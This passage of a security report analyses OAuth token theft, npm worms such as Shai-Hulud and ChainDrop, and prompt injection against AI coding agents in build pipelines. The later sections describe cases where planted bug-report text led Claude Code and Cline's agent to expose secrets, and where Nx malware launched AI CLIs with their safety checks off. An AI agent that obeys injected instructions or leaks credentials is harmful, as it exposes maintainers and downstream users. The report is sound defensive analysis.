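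The evidence that intruders used the stolen secrets to enter other systems is less complete. Cloudflare saw the intruders try a token belonging to one of its customers on 9 August, three days before they entered its own tenant. The token was invalid, but Cloudflare thinks it may have come from an earlier Drift victim. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) reports that Gainsight, whose customer-management software also connects to Salesforce, had confirmed that it was a Drift victim. That autumn, intruders broke into Gainsight, where they could reach tokens for more than 200 organisations, and reused its tokens in the same way. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that a member of the criminal group ShinyHunters said the intruders had got in using secrets from the Drift theft. The order of events is consistent with that claim, but criminals'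 accounts of their own attacks are unreliable. AlgeriaTech's *The Anatomy of a SaaS Supply Chain Cascade* reports a more damaging case, in which ShinyHunters found Google Cloud credentials for the outsourcing firm TELUS Digital in the Drift data and used them to enter its databases.

### Okta and Zscaler

Okta, which sells login services, had connected Drift to Salesforce but had configured its Salesforce tenant to accept Drift's token only from a list of approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the intruders tried the stolen token and failed because their address was not on the list.

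Zscaler had not restricted addresses in this way. The intruders took customers' names and contact details, licensing information and the text of some support tickets. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but left the token active until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it. If Zscaler had cancelled the grant when it stopped using Drift, the intruders could not have used the stolen token.

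This comparison is about as controlled as real break-ins allow, because the intruders, the kind of token and the few weeks involved were the same. It supports the view that operators are responsible for safe deployment more strongly than the Microsoft cases do, since customers in those cases had no setting that would have helped. Drift had published the IP addresses it used, and Salesforce could block connections from addresses not on a list. Faster patching would not have helped, since Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform.

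But very few customers seem to have used the setting. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that restricting addresses can take days or weeks of testing and needs help from every vendor involved. Many hosted services do not offer it. More than 20 of the nearly 40 companies that had publicly disclosed being affected by the campaign were security vendors. If firms like these don't restrict addresses, a small business with two IT staff is unlikely to. Drift used the same addresses for every customer, so Salesforce could in principle have obtained the list once and applied it to every customer's Drift connection by default.

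### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Vercel runs websites and web applications for other companies. Context.ai makes AI agents, and in June 2025 it released an "AI Office Suite" whose agents could write documents and act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and chose "Allow All" when asked for permissions. OX Security's *Supply Chain Attack Hits Vercel* (2026) reports that this gave Context.ai full read access to the employee's Google Drive.

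Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the attack to about February 2026, when malware stole credentials from a Context.ai employee who had reportedly downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox. In March an intruder used the credentials to enter Context.ai's AWS environment. Context.ai noticed, hired investigators, closed the environment and notified one customer it had identified as affected. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens as well.

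One of those tokens gave access to the Vercel employee's Google account. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over that account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account and then entered the company's internal systems. Vercel has not disclosed exactly how the intruder got from the Google account to the Vercel account.

Once inside, the intruder read customers' environment variables, which are named settings that a hosting platform passes to a program when it runs. Some are harmless, such as the name of a colour theme, but others are passwords that developers put there to keep them out of the source code. One project's variables may therefore give an intruder access to its database, payment account and email service.

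Vercel described the affected customers as a "limited subset" and later found a small number of additional compromised accounts, but gave no total. Trend Micro points to a customer who said OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, about a leaked key that he had stored only at Vercel. This single report does not show that Vercel knew of the breach by then, but it suggests that at least one secret had already leaked.

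### The setting that protected a secret

SANS reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company stores all customers' variables encrypted. That protects them if someone steals a disk, but it did little here because Vercel's systems would decrypt an ordinary variable for anyone with sufficient access, which the intruder had obtained.

Customers could have prevented this by storing their secrets as sensitive variables. Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, published well before the breach, announced this second type of variable, which the customer's program can use but nobody can view again. All the variables Vercel identified as compromised were of the ordinary, readable type. Customers had to mark each secret as sensitive when creating it, unless the team's owner had turned on a policy that did so for everyone.

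Vercel has since changed the default, though not everywhere at once. Around 20 April, the day after the disclosure, it released a version of its command-line tool that made new variables for live sites and their preview versions sensitive unless the developer opted out. *Sensitive Env Vars*, a Vercel lesson for customers, still told them in late July to flip a switch on the website that it described as "easy to miss". By the end of August, Vercel had replaced the switch with a choice between two types, Config for readable settings and Secret for hidden ones. Developers using the website are now less likely to accidentally leave a password readable. The command-line tool still defaults to Secret for everything except development.

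The new default applies only to new variables, so existing ones stay readable until their owners change them. Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables* describes a longer procedure for variables that a connected service created. The customer has to disconnect the service, replace its secrets, reconnect it and redeploy the project.

Vercel also retired the team-wide policy because it hid harmless settings along with secrets, according to *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. An optional new policy requires a live site's secrets to differ from those used in testing, so a leaked test password won't open the live database. The new policy does not stop a developer from mistakenly saving a password as Config, which the old policy would have prevented.

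In its 2023 guidance, CISA asked software makers to consider turning on a protection by default if it would have stopped a breach, and Vercel has largely done that for new secrets. But the customer's own program must still receive these secrets, so an intruder who can change the program can make it reveal them.

### Scope and lifetime

An OAuth grant has a scope, which is what the application may read or change, and its tokens have a lifetime. To see how much each matters, suppose a company keeps 500,000 records in Salesforce and its chatbot needs only 2,000 recent contacts. If a thief steals a token at a random moment, half its lifetime remains on average.

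| | 90-day broad token | One-hour narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Records within reach | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| Average time left when stolen | 45 days (1,080 hours) | 30 minutes |
| Records multiplied by hours | 540 million | 1,000 |

The last measure, by which the narrow token reduces exposure 540,000 times, overstates the benefit of a short lifetime. The export from Cloudflare took three minutes and 22 seconds, and a one-hour token stolen at a random moment has at least that long left about 94 per cent of the time. If a thief copies everything immediately, nearly all the benefit comes from the narrower scope, which cuts the loss from 500,000 records to 2,000.

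Short token lifetimes are more effective against intruders who work over days or weeks. The intruders at Cloudflare logged in on four days and were active on a fifth, and Zscaler's token still worked weeks after the company had stopped using Drift. With one-hour tokens, the thieves would have had to keep getting new ones from Drift's servers.

That benefit largely disappears if intruders also steal the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that an application exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. This exchange saves the user from having to click "Allow" every hour, but a thief with the refresh token can make it too. The Hacker News reported that the Drift intruders took refresh tokens as well, so one-hour access tokens would hardly have slowed them. Some platforms require the application's own secret before they accept a refresh token, but an intruder who has searched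 the application's servers may also have that secret.

A platform can limit the damage from stolen refresh tokens by giving them a final expiry date and replacing them at every use. If the thief and the real application then present the same token, the platform can tell that it was copied and cancel the grant. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week, which makes an old stolen copy useless, but an intruder still inside the vendor's systems can take the new one.

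A refresh token cannot widen the original grant, so a narrow scope still limits what a thief can reach. Drift needed to create records of new enquiries and perhaps to recognise returning customers, but it is hard to see why it needed to export years of old support tickets. Likewise, Context.ai's agents could have worked with the documents a user selected, without permission to read the whole Drive.

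### Tying a token to its application

A sender-constrained token works only with proof that the sender is the application that received it. One method, called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), works as follows:

1. The application creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. The platform issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the public key.
3. With every request, the application uses the private key to sign a short statement of what it is requesting and when.
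4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint.

Mutual TLS does much the same using a certificate that the application presents when it opens an encrypted connection. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended bound tokens of this kind after the 2023 Microsoft intrusion.

Bradbury told CyberScoop that DPoP could have prevented the central problem in the Drift theft. That is true only if the intruders could not also have copied the private keys. Mandiant found that they had taken secrets from environment variables at Salesloft, and keys stored in the same place would probably have been stolen too. If Drift had kept the keys in a hardware module, the intruders could have used them only while they controlled Drift's servers. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) claims more modestly that such controls make attacks harder, give defenders time and make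 intruders easier to detect. This claim is more credible, given that Okta sells products that support DPoP.

Okta's address list has a similar limit. The intruders had been inside Drift's AWS environment, and the list would have let them through if they had sent their requests from Drift's approved addresses. But they would have had to stay on Salesloft's systems, where Salesloft might have noticed them.

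Either control could have stopped the thief from using the token stolen from Context.ai, provided Google enforced it and the thief lacked the matching key or an approved address. Customers cannot add these protections themselves, because the service that accepts the token has to check the key or address.

Administrator approval would have taken effect earlier, because when an employee clicks "Allow All", the request goes to an administrator and the application gets no access until someone agrees. Context.ai says Vercel's settings let the employee grant the permissions without an administrator. Context.ai has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a stricter setting could have kept the intruder out of Vercel's Google Workspace. Approval would have helped much less against the Drift theft, because companies had deliberately adopted Drift. Sam Curry, Zscaler's chief information security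 officer, says Drift's maker had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

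## Package registries and build pipelines: Shai-Hulud and its successors

Drift's stolen tokens let the thieves copy a company's records. A stolen token for publishing software is more dangerous, because its holder can alter programs that other people install, and an altered program can steal more tokens. In September 2025 attackers automated this cycle with a program called Shai-Hulud, and its variants were still spreading a year later.

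### Dependencies, install scripts and build jobs

A package is reusable code that a developer publishes for others, and a registry is a service that distributes packages. The largest registry is npm, which distributes JavaScript packages. GitHub, which owns npm, reports that developers publish more than 30,000 packages to the registry each day.

Most packages need other packages. For example, a developer who installs ESLint, a popular tool that checks code for mistakes, also gets file-entry-cache, which tracks which files have changed. That package needs flat-cache, which needs keyv, a small library for storing data. The developer may never have heard of these three packages. A package also usually accepts a range of versions of each package it needs, so a fresh installation may include a release published that morning.

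npm has traditionally let a package run a program of its own during installation, called an install script. Some packages need one to prepare code for the user's particular machine. The script runs with the access of whoever started the installation, so keyv's maintainers, or someone who has stolen their token, could read an ESLint user's saved credentials before the user has even opened ESLint.

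Build pipelines usually install packages with nobody watching. GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, divides the work into jobs. The job that publishes a package needs permission to publish, and the job that puts a website online needs credentials for the cloud account where the site runs. A malicious package installed in either job can get the same access.

### How Shai-Hulud spread

GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud on 14 September 2025. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next without further help. The campaign began with a package called @ctrl/tinycolor, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025). CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) and Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe the same cycle:

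1. A developer or build job installs an altered package, and the install script starts the worm.
2. The worm searches the machine for npm, GitHub and cloud credentials.
3. It sends them to the attackers and also posts them in a new public GitHub repository under the victim's account.
4. It logs in to npm with the stolen token, finds the victim's other packages, adds itself to them and publishes new versions.
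5. Other maintainers install those versions, and the worm steals their tokens.

The design flaw was in the fourth step, where npm accepted a token as sufficient proof that the maintainer wanted to publish. One token could cover every package that person maintained.

A worm keeps growing only if each victim leads, on average, to more than one further victim. If a worm spreads from each compromised maintainer to three others, the fifth round adds 243 maintainers. If a new default blocks 70 per cent of those infections, each maintainer leads to an average of only 0.9 more, and the outbreak dies out. A protection can therefore stop a worm without reaching everybody, but it has to reach most people, which optional settings rarely do.

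CISA counted over 500 packages in the September wave. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. The second count is probably more careful, since the worm could publish several versions of one package.

The second wave came on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 1,092 altered versions of 796 packages, which together had over 20 million downloads a week. The new worm ran before the package had finished installing and altered up to 100 packages per victim. If it found no GitHub credentials on a machine, it looked up and used ones it had posted from earlier victims. If it could neither spread nor send anything out, it tried to delete the user's files.

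The worm posted the secrets it stole in public repositories, so outsiders could estimate the scale of the theft. Datadog Security Labs found over 14,000 repositories under more than 500 users, and Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) later put the total above 26,000. Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025) cites an estimate of about 1,000 new repositories every half hour. Datadog's figures average about 28 repositories per user, so the repository counts exaggerate the number of victims. The user count is too low because the worm sometimes posted one victim's secrets under another's name.

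At least some of the November infections seem to have started in build pipelines. Datadog noticed that an outsider had submitted a suspicious pull request (a proposed code change) to the AsyncAPI project shortly before the outbreak. PostHog, whose packages the worm altered, later said that an attacker had stolen its npm token through a malicious change to its code.

### Publishing without a stored token

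After the September wave, GitHub deleted the altered packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* describes a more lasting response. npm would retire its old type of token and limit new publishing tokens to seven days. Maintainers could also publish from their own machines with a second proof of identity, or use trusted publishing, which works without a stored token:

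1. The maintainer tells npm once which repository and which workflow may publish the package. A workflow is a file of instructions for the pipeline.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives the job a short-lived signed token that identifies the repository and workflow.
3. npm checks the signature and compares the token with the maintainer's instructions.
4. If they match, npm accepts the release.

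Trusted publishing leaves no publishing token on a laptop or in the pipeline's settings for a thief to steal between releases. PyPI, Python's main package registry, introduced it in April 2023. npm added it only in July 2025, two months before Shai-Hulud, and GitHub had planned for gradual adoption.

A year later, attackers were still finding stored tokens. According to Microsoft, the August 2026 worm checked whether each stolen npm token could publish without a second proof of identity, and spread using the ones that could. Trusted publishing also makes the pipeline a more valuable target, since whoever controls the approved workflow can publish.

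### TeamPCP, Trivy and LiteLLM

A criminal group called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, focused on build pipelines in 2026. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the group claimed responsibility in late March for compromising several widely used projects, including Trivy, which scans software for known vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM, which connects a company's programs to AI models from many providers. The group got in through altered PyPI packages and malicious pull requests, then planted a program that stole AWS keys, GitHub tokens and other secrets from build machines. It made money from the stolen secrets by working with ransomware and extortion gangs.

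Trivy was a good target because careful projects run a scanner automatically on every change. If a pipeline gives the scanner's job access to its secrets, an altered scanner can steal them. Google does not explain how the attackers moved from Trivy to LiteLLM, but a publishing credential stolen from LiteLLM's pipeline would have been enough.

LiteLLM was valuable to attackers because it is an AI gateway, which may hold a company's credentials for every AI provider the company uses. One altered package could therefore expose accounts at several providers, much as one break-in at Drift exposed hundreds of Salesforce tenants.

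*5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a further burst of attacks on 18 and 19 May, including another self-spreading npm worm, altered GitHub Actions components and a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension had 2.2 million installs, and attackers used it to breach GitHub itself. Kurmi argues that traditional security tools stopped none of these attacks. His company, StepSecurity, sells an alternative, but later events give his argument some support. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the security firm Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases after a gap of 111 days, which would place its previous appearance around the May attacks. The program got through even though npm scans every new version for malware.

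The August 2026 worm, named ChainDrop by researchers, reached keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, which come with ESLint. Microsoft counted more than 400 altered packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives Aikido's count of over 1,300. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the affected packages had over two billion installs a month. That figure indicates the packages' normal reach, not how many people installed an altered version.

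Microsoft classifies ChainDrop as a Shai-Hulud variant but does not name the group behind it. TeamPCP's malware is now public, so a resemblance to it is weak evidence of who was responsible.

### Valid attestations for altered packages

A job that releases a package through trusted publishing must briefly hold its identity token. Google reported in September 2026 that TeamPCP's malware takes these tokens from the memory of running GitHub Actions jobs, according to *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026). The tokens' short lifetime offers little protection because the malware is already running in the job and can publish at once.

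Packages the group published this way had valid provenance attestations at SLSA Build Level 3, according to *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026). SLSA is a graded standard for building software and recording its origin. Level 3 requires the build service to isolate jobs from one another and to keep the signing key inaccessible to the steps within a job, so that a job cannot forge its own provenance record.

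A signed build record can be accurate even when the package contains code that nobody reviewed. Suppose a pipeline fetches the reviewed source of a weather app, runs a scanner and packages the result. An altered scanner could add a few lines of code after the fetch. The build service would then sign a record that correctly lists the repository, the workflow and the source version but does not show the added code.

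This seems to have happened to keyv. According to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), an article on a Russian Linux news site, the attackers took over the project's release process on GitHub Actions and published version 6.0.0 through trusted publishing. Microsoft thinks the campaign began with stolen maintainer credentials. Both explanations can be right, because someone who controls a maintainer's GitHub account may be able to change the workflow that npm trusts.

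Attestations still help detect a cruder attack, in which a thief publishes from their own machine with a stolen npm token. The thief cannot obtain an attestation from the project's pipeline, so a package that suddenly lacks one deserves investigation. Many of the August releases also had no matching change in the project's source code. Rebuilding a package from the same source on an unrelated machine and comparing the results could reveal tampering inside a pipeline. This requires a build that produces identical output every time, and it cannot detect malicious code already in the source.

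Google also found that TeamPCP collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Buyers can then use expensive models at the victim's expense. Prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

Careless storage makes such credentials easier to find. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, detected 28.65 million new leaks in public GitHub code in 2025. In *The Credential Layer Is Expanding Faster Than Security Teams Can See It*, a 2026 article on the site The Hacker News, the company says that leaks of AI-service credentials rose by 81 per cent.

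### The new defaults

By July 2026, GitHub had changed several defaults in npm and GitHub Actions and added some optional controls. The table shows the status of the main countermeasures that summer.

| Countermeasure | Status | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | Optional | Maintainer, once per package |
| Staged publishing | Optional since May 2026 | Maintainer, at each release |
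| Install scripts off | Default in npm version 12 | User, by upgrading |
| Three-day wait before routine updates | Default in Dependabot since July 2026 | Nobody |
| Minimum release age in npm | Optional | User |
| Pinned versions | Optional | User |
| Block on outsiders' code in risky jobs | Default since June 2026 | Nobody, unless a project opts out |
| Read-only cache for untrusted jobs | In force since June 2026 | Nobody |
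| Firewall for build jobs | Preview that only records traffic | Project, by reading the records |

The change to install scripts is probably the most useful against worms, because the September, November and August waves all relied on these scripts. Users can still approve scripts for individual packages that need them. But malicious code can also run when someone first uses the package, which in a build pipeline may be a few minutes later, when the tests start. The change will also break some builds whose owners never checked what ran during installation. Microsoft was still urging people to move to version 12 in August, so the safer default had not yet reached everyone.

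With staged publishing, the pipeline uploads a new version, but npm holds it until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege. A worm that controls the pipeline can upload a release but cannot publish it, so it can no longer spread by itself. A maintainer who approves a release without checking it can still let the worm through.

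Staged publishing lets the same maintainer start and approve a release. Requiring a second person to approve it would protect better against an attacker who has taken over one maintainer's accounts and devices, but a project with only one maintainer could not meet that requirement.

#### Pinned versions

Pinning a version means specifying exactly which release to install. A lockfile does this for a project's whole chain of dependencies, so a new malicious release has no effect until someone updates the file. In September 2025 CISA advised developers to pin npm packages to safe releases from before the 16th.

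Pipelines also need to pin the ready-made components they use, such as scanners, to exact code. Projects often refer to a component by a version label, which the component's owner or an intruder can move to different code. GitHub recommends using the full commit identifier instead, a fingerprint of one exact state of the code. This protects a project only if the pinned component does not download something newer when it runs. Pinning also preserves old vulnerabilities until somebody updates the pin.

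#### Isolated build jobs

Open-source projects let strangers propose changes and often test them automatically. This is safe if the test job has no secrets and cannot affect other jobs. But one GitHub workflow trigger gives the workflow the project's own privileges even when a stranger's pull request started it. If the workflow then fetches and runs the proposed code, that code can steal the project's credentials.

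Since June, GitHub's standard component for fetching code has refused to do this in the commonly exploited cases unless the project opts out, which makes it secure by default in the strict sense. GitHub also added the change to older versions, so it reached projects that had pinned one.

The cache was a less obvious connection between jobs. Jobs save time by reusing files that earlier jobs stored there. A stranger's test job could leave an altered file in the cache, and the publishing job, which holds credentials, would later use it. Untrusted jobs can now read the shared cache but not change it. These measures close two common routes from a stranger's proposal to a project's credentials. They do not help when malicious code arrives in a dependency of the publishing job, or when an AI coding agent in the pipeline follows instructions in text that a stranger wrote.

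### Waiting periods and urgent fixes

Faster patching would have made no difference in the Microsoft cases, but fast updating is harmful against a package worm because the first people to install a new version are the first victims. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, therefore now waits until a release is three days old.

A project that waited three days would probably never have received a proposal to install a package altered in the November wave. Thefts surged on the morning of 24 November, and the last altered package Datadog saw appeared that evening. The wait also works against malware that no scanner recognises yet, provided that somebody identifies it within the three days.

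One commenter in InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) calls waiting to install new packages the "lowest tech solution" imaginable for a company with GitHub's resources. A delay gives security firms time to examine new packages, which they do without waiting for victims. This addresses the common worry that nobody will discover the malware if everybody waits. A delay does less against malware that stays inactive for a week.

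Waiting can also delay repairs. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately, but only if someone has identified the release as a security fix. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without realising its importance, or publish the fix before the warning. Attackers can then compare the old and new code to work out the flaw, while users who wait remain exposed for up to three extra days. That interval is more dangerous now that AI models can find flaws for tens of dollars.

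For routine updates, three days is probably a good exchange.

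## AI coding agents that read untrusted text while holding secrets

Many software projects now run a coding agent in their build pipeline to sort bug reports or review proposed changes. On a public project, strangers write much of the text the agent reads. The job that runs the agent may also hold credentials, so someone with no permission to change the project's code can try to exploit them through prompt injection.

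### The Claude Code GitHub Action

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Its GitHub Action is a ready-made component that runs the agent in GitHub's pipeline service in response to events in a project, such as a contributor opening a pull request. In that case, the component puts the title, description, comments and changed code into a prompt, and Claude posts a review. Some projects also let Claude edit files and open its own pull requests.

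Microsoft (2026) studied the component after seeing prompt injection attempts in public projects that used AI tools from several vendors. Some attackers hid instructions in HTML comments, which GitHub hides when it displays a bug report but the model still receives. In another case, a supposed feature request led a bot to propose a change that would have stolen login sessions from readers of a documentation site. That project was a copy of a well-known one, and Microsoft thinks the attacker was practicing on it.

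The temporary machine that runs a pipeline job may hold the project's GitHub token, cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for other services. In Microsoft's test, the secret was an Anthropic API key, which the agent needs in order to call the model.

Anthropic had anticipated this kind of theft. When a workflow accepts requests from people without permission to change the project, the component runs Claude's commands in a sandbox, which limits what the commands can reach, and removes secrets from the environment variables it passes to them. But Claude's separate file-reading tool ran in the main program, outside the sandbox. Linux lets a program read its own environment variables as if they were a file, so this tool could read all of the main program's environment variables, including the API key.

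Microsoft planted instructions in the kind of text Claude reads from bug reports, and Claude opened the list. The instructions described the task as a compliance review and requested the key in a slightly altered form. This got past both Claude's training against revealing credentials and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets. An attacker could then have collected the key through a web request, a public comment or the job's log, depending on which tools the project had enabled. Microsoft ran the test in a laboratory project, but attackers can look up a public project's settings in its workflow files.

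Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, in version 2.1.128, by stopping the reading tool from opening some sensitive system files. The fix blocks listed files and allows the rest, which is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. According to Microsoft, the key would not have been there to read if the reading tool had run in the same sandbox as the commands.

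### How Cline's bug-sorting agent exposed its releases

Cline is another coding agent, available from npm or as a code editor extension. *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how Cline's maker used the Claude Code component to sort bug reports. Any GitHub user could file a report, and Claude could run commands while analysing it.

The sorting job had no publishing token. It could read the source code and write to bug reports, but not change the code. However, it shared GitHub's cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who took control of Claude could alter cache files to run code in the release job, where that code could access the publishing credentials.

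The events took about eight weeks:

- **21 December 2025:** Cline added the sorting workflow.
- **1 January 2026:** Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately. Cline did not act on the report.
- **By 31 January:** An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened and closed multiple test reports, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).
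- **9 February:** Khan published the flaw. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working.
- **17 February:** Someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline. A corrected version replaced it about eight hours later.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites the grith.ai blog's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of developers affected may be lower.

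The altered release was identical to the previous version except that it installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Cline describes this as harmless, but grith.ai points out that OpenClaw has full access to the machine it runs on. The harm was small only because the attacker chose not to publish malware, which the same token would have allowed.

Cline explains how an attacker could have obtained the token through the cache but does not document the theft. According to grith.ai, the attacker did inject a prompt through the title of a bug report. Khan had found signs of compromise in the nightly release jobs, which makes that account plausible.

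Cline could have prevented this attack with its own settings, but it had chosen to accept requests from everyone and to let Claude run commands. A faster response would also have helped, since the workflow stayed in place for 39 days after Khan's report. The connection through the cache was harder for an operator to notice because it existed even for workflows that did not deliberately use caching. GitHub later barred untrusted jobs from changing the shared cache, a rule aimed at this kind of connection.

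Cline no longer uses an AI agent to sort bug reports. It says any future automation will have read-only access and won't be able to run commands. It has also stopped using the cache in publishing jobs and moved to trusted publishing. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works. In February it had relied on an npm management page that showed no active tokens, although the exposed token was still valid.

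### Nx: malware that used the victim's own agents

At Cline, untrusted text led an agent to run an attacker's code. In the Nx attack of August 2025, malware already running on developers' machines used the coding agents it found there. Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, had 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025).

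The first stage of the attack did not involve AI. Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, explains that an Nx workflow inserted pull request titles into a command to check them. An attacker put commands in a title and used them to obtain a GitHub token. With that token, they ran the project's publishing workflow with an altered script that sent them the npm token. On 26 August they published malicious versions of several packages, which stayed available for four hours.

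The GitHub token could change the project because Nx still used GitHub's original default, which gave workflows read and write access. GitHub had made read-only access the default in February 2023, but only for new projects. Vercel's new default for secrets leaves existing customers exposed in the same way.

When a developer installed an altered package, a script searched the machine for sensitive data and posted it in a public GitHub repository. Snyk, a security company, reports that the script also tried to start Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q with their safety checks switched off and instructions to look for sensitive files. The malware already had the developer's access, so the agents gave it no new access, but they could recognise secrets in places the attackers had not listed.

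Approval prompts offer no protection here, because whoever starts the agent can choose its settings. Strumpflohner advises developers to keep fewer unprotected credentials on their machines, which helps whether a script or an agent searches for them. Nx has also adopted trusted publishing and now requires a person to approve each release using two-factor authentication.

### Three ingredients and the Rule of Two

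In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, whoever supplies the untrusted content can make it fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Vendors have usually responded to reports of this attack by blocking the agent's way of sending data out. But users can recreate the combination by connecting tools from different makers, which no single vendor can prevent.

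Willison distrusts filters that are claimed to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who files twenty bug reports has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Better models reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one benchmark, attacks on its Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5 to 6 per cent.

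Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's warning into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta counts a session as new only when the agent restarts with an empty context, since instructions it read earlier could still affect it. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, because an agent hijacked by prompt injection can also do harm by deleting files or merging code.

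Under the rule, the designer chooses which property to remove. An email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work in a test mailbox with no private data, or draft replies for its owner to approve. Other designs, such as CaMeL, track which data came from untrusted sources and restrict its use.

Willison, commenting as simonw (2025), objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can be harmful together even without access to private data. Cline is a good example. A designer who looked only at the sorting job's permissions would have seen no publishing credentials and might have concluded that the job lacked property B, but the cache gave the job an indirect route to those credentials. Meta accepts that following the rule is not sufficient and that designers still need least privilege. To apply the rule properly, designers also have to trace everything the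 agent can affect, including files that another job will use later.

### A worked example: sorting bug reports

Suppose a small open-source library uses an agent to label bug reports and reply to the people who file them. The maintainer first puts everything in one job. The agent reads each report, can run commands and post comments, and has the library's npm publishing token in its environment variables, so it has all three properties. A stranger hides an instruction in a report, the agent follows it and posts the token in a comment, and the stranger uses the token to publish a malicious version of the library. The token keeps working after the job ends, until the maintainer revokes it.

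The maintainer then divides the work into three jobs:

1. The agent reads the report and the public source code. It holds no secrets and cannot change anything on GitHub. Its only output is a proposed label and a short reply.
2. A small conventional program checks the proposal. It accepts only labels from a fixed list, allows one reply per report and removes links. It then applies the result with a token that can do nothing except update bug reports.
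3. A release job publishes the library when the maintainer approves a reviewed version. It does not read bug reports or use any files from the other jobs.

| | One job | Three jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets the agent can reach | Publishing token and model key | None |
| Changes the agent can make | Anything its commands and tokens allow | None directly |
| Who can publish | Anyone who controls the agent | The maintainer |
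| Likely worst result of an injection | A malicious release to every user | A wrong label or misleading reply |

The injection may succeed just as often in the second design, but it can do far less damage. A stranger could still get the agent to label a serious flaw as a duplicate. If the source code were private, the agent would also have property B, and a reply could leak parts of the code. The maintainer would then have to approve replies before the program posted them.

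This design resembles GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in GitHub's pipelines. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it should not. The agent has read-only access to GitHub and places its proposed changes in a queue, which conventional programs check after the agent has finished. The project's owner can, for example, limit each run to three pull requests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly recommends that a coding agent be allowed to propose a fix but not merge it.

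GitHub can also limit which reports and comments an agent sees, based on the author's relationship to the project and whether anyone has vetted the text since, according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. This suits an agent that writes code for the maintainers but is less suitable for one that sorts bug reports, because strangers file many of them and somebody would have to vet each of those first.

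### Sandboxes and credential proxies

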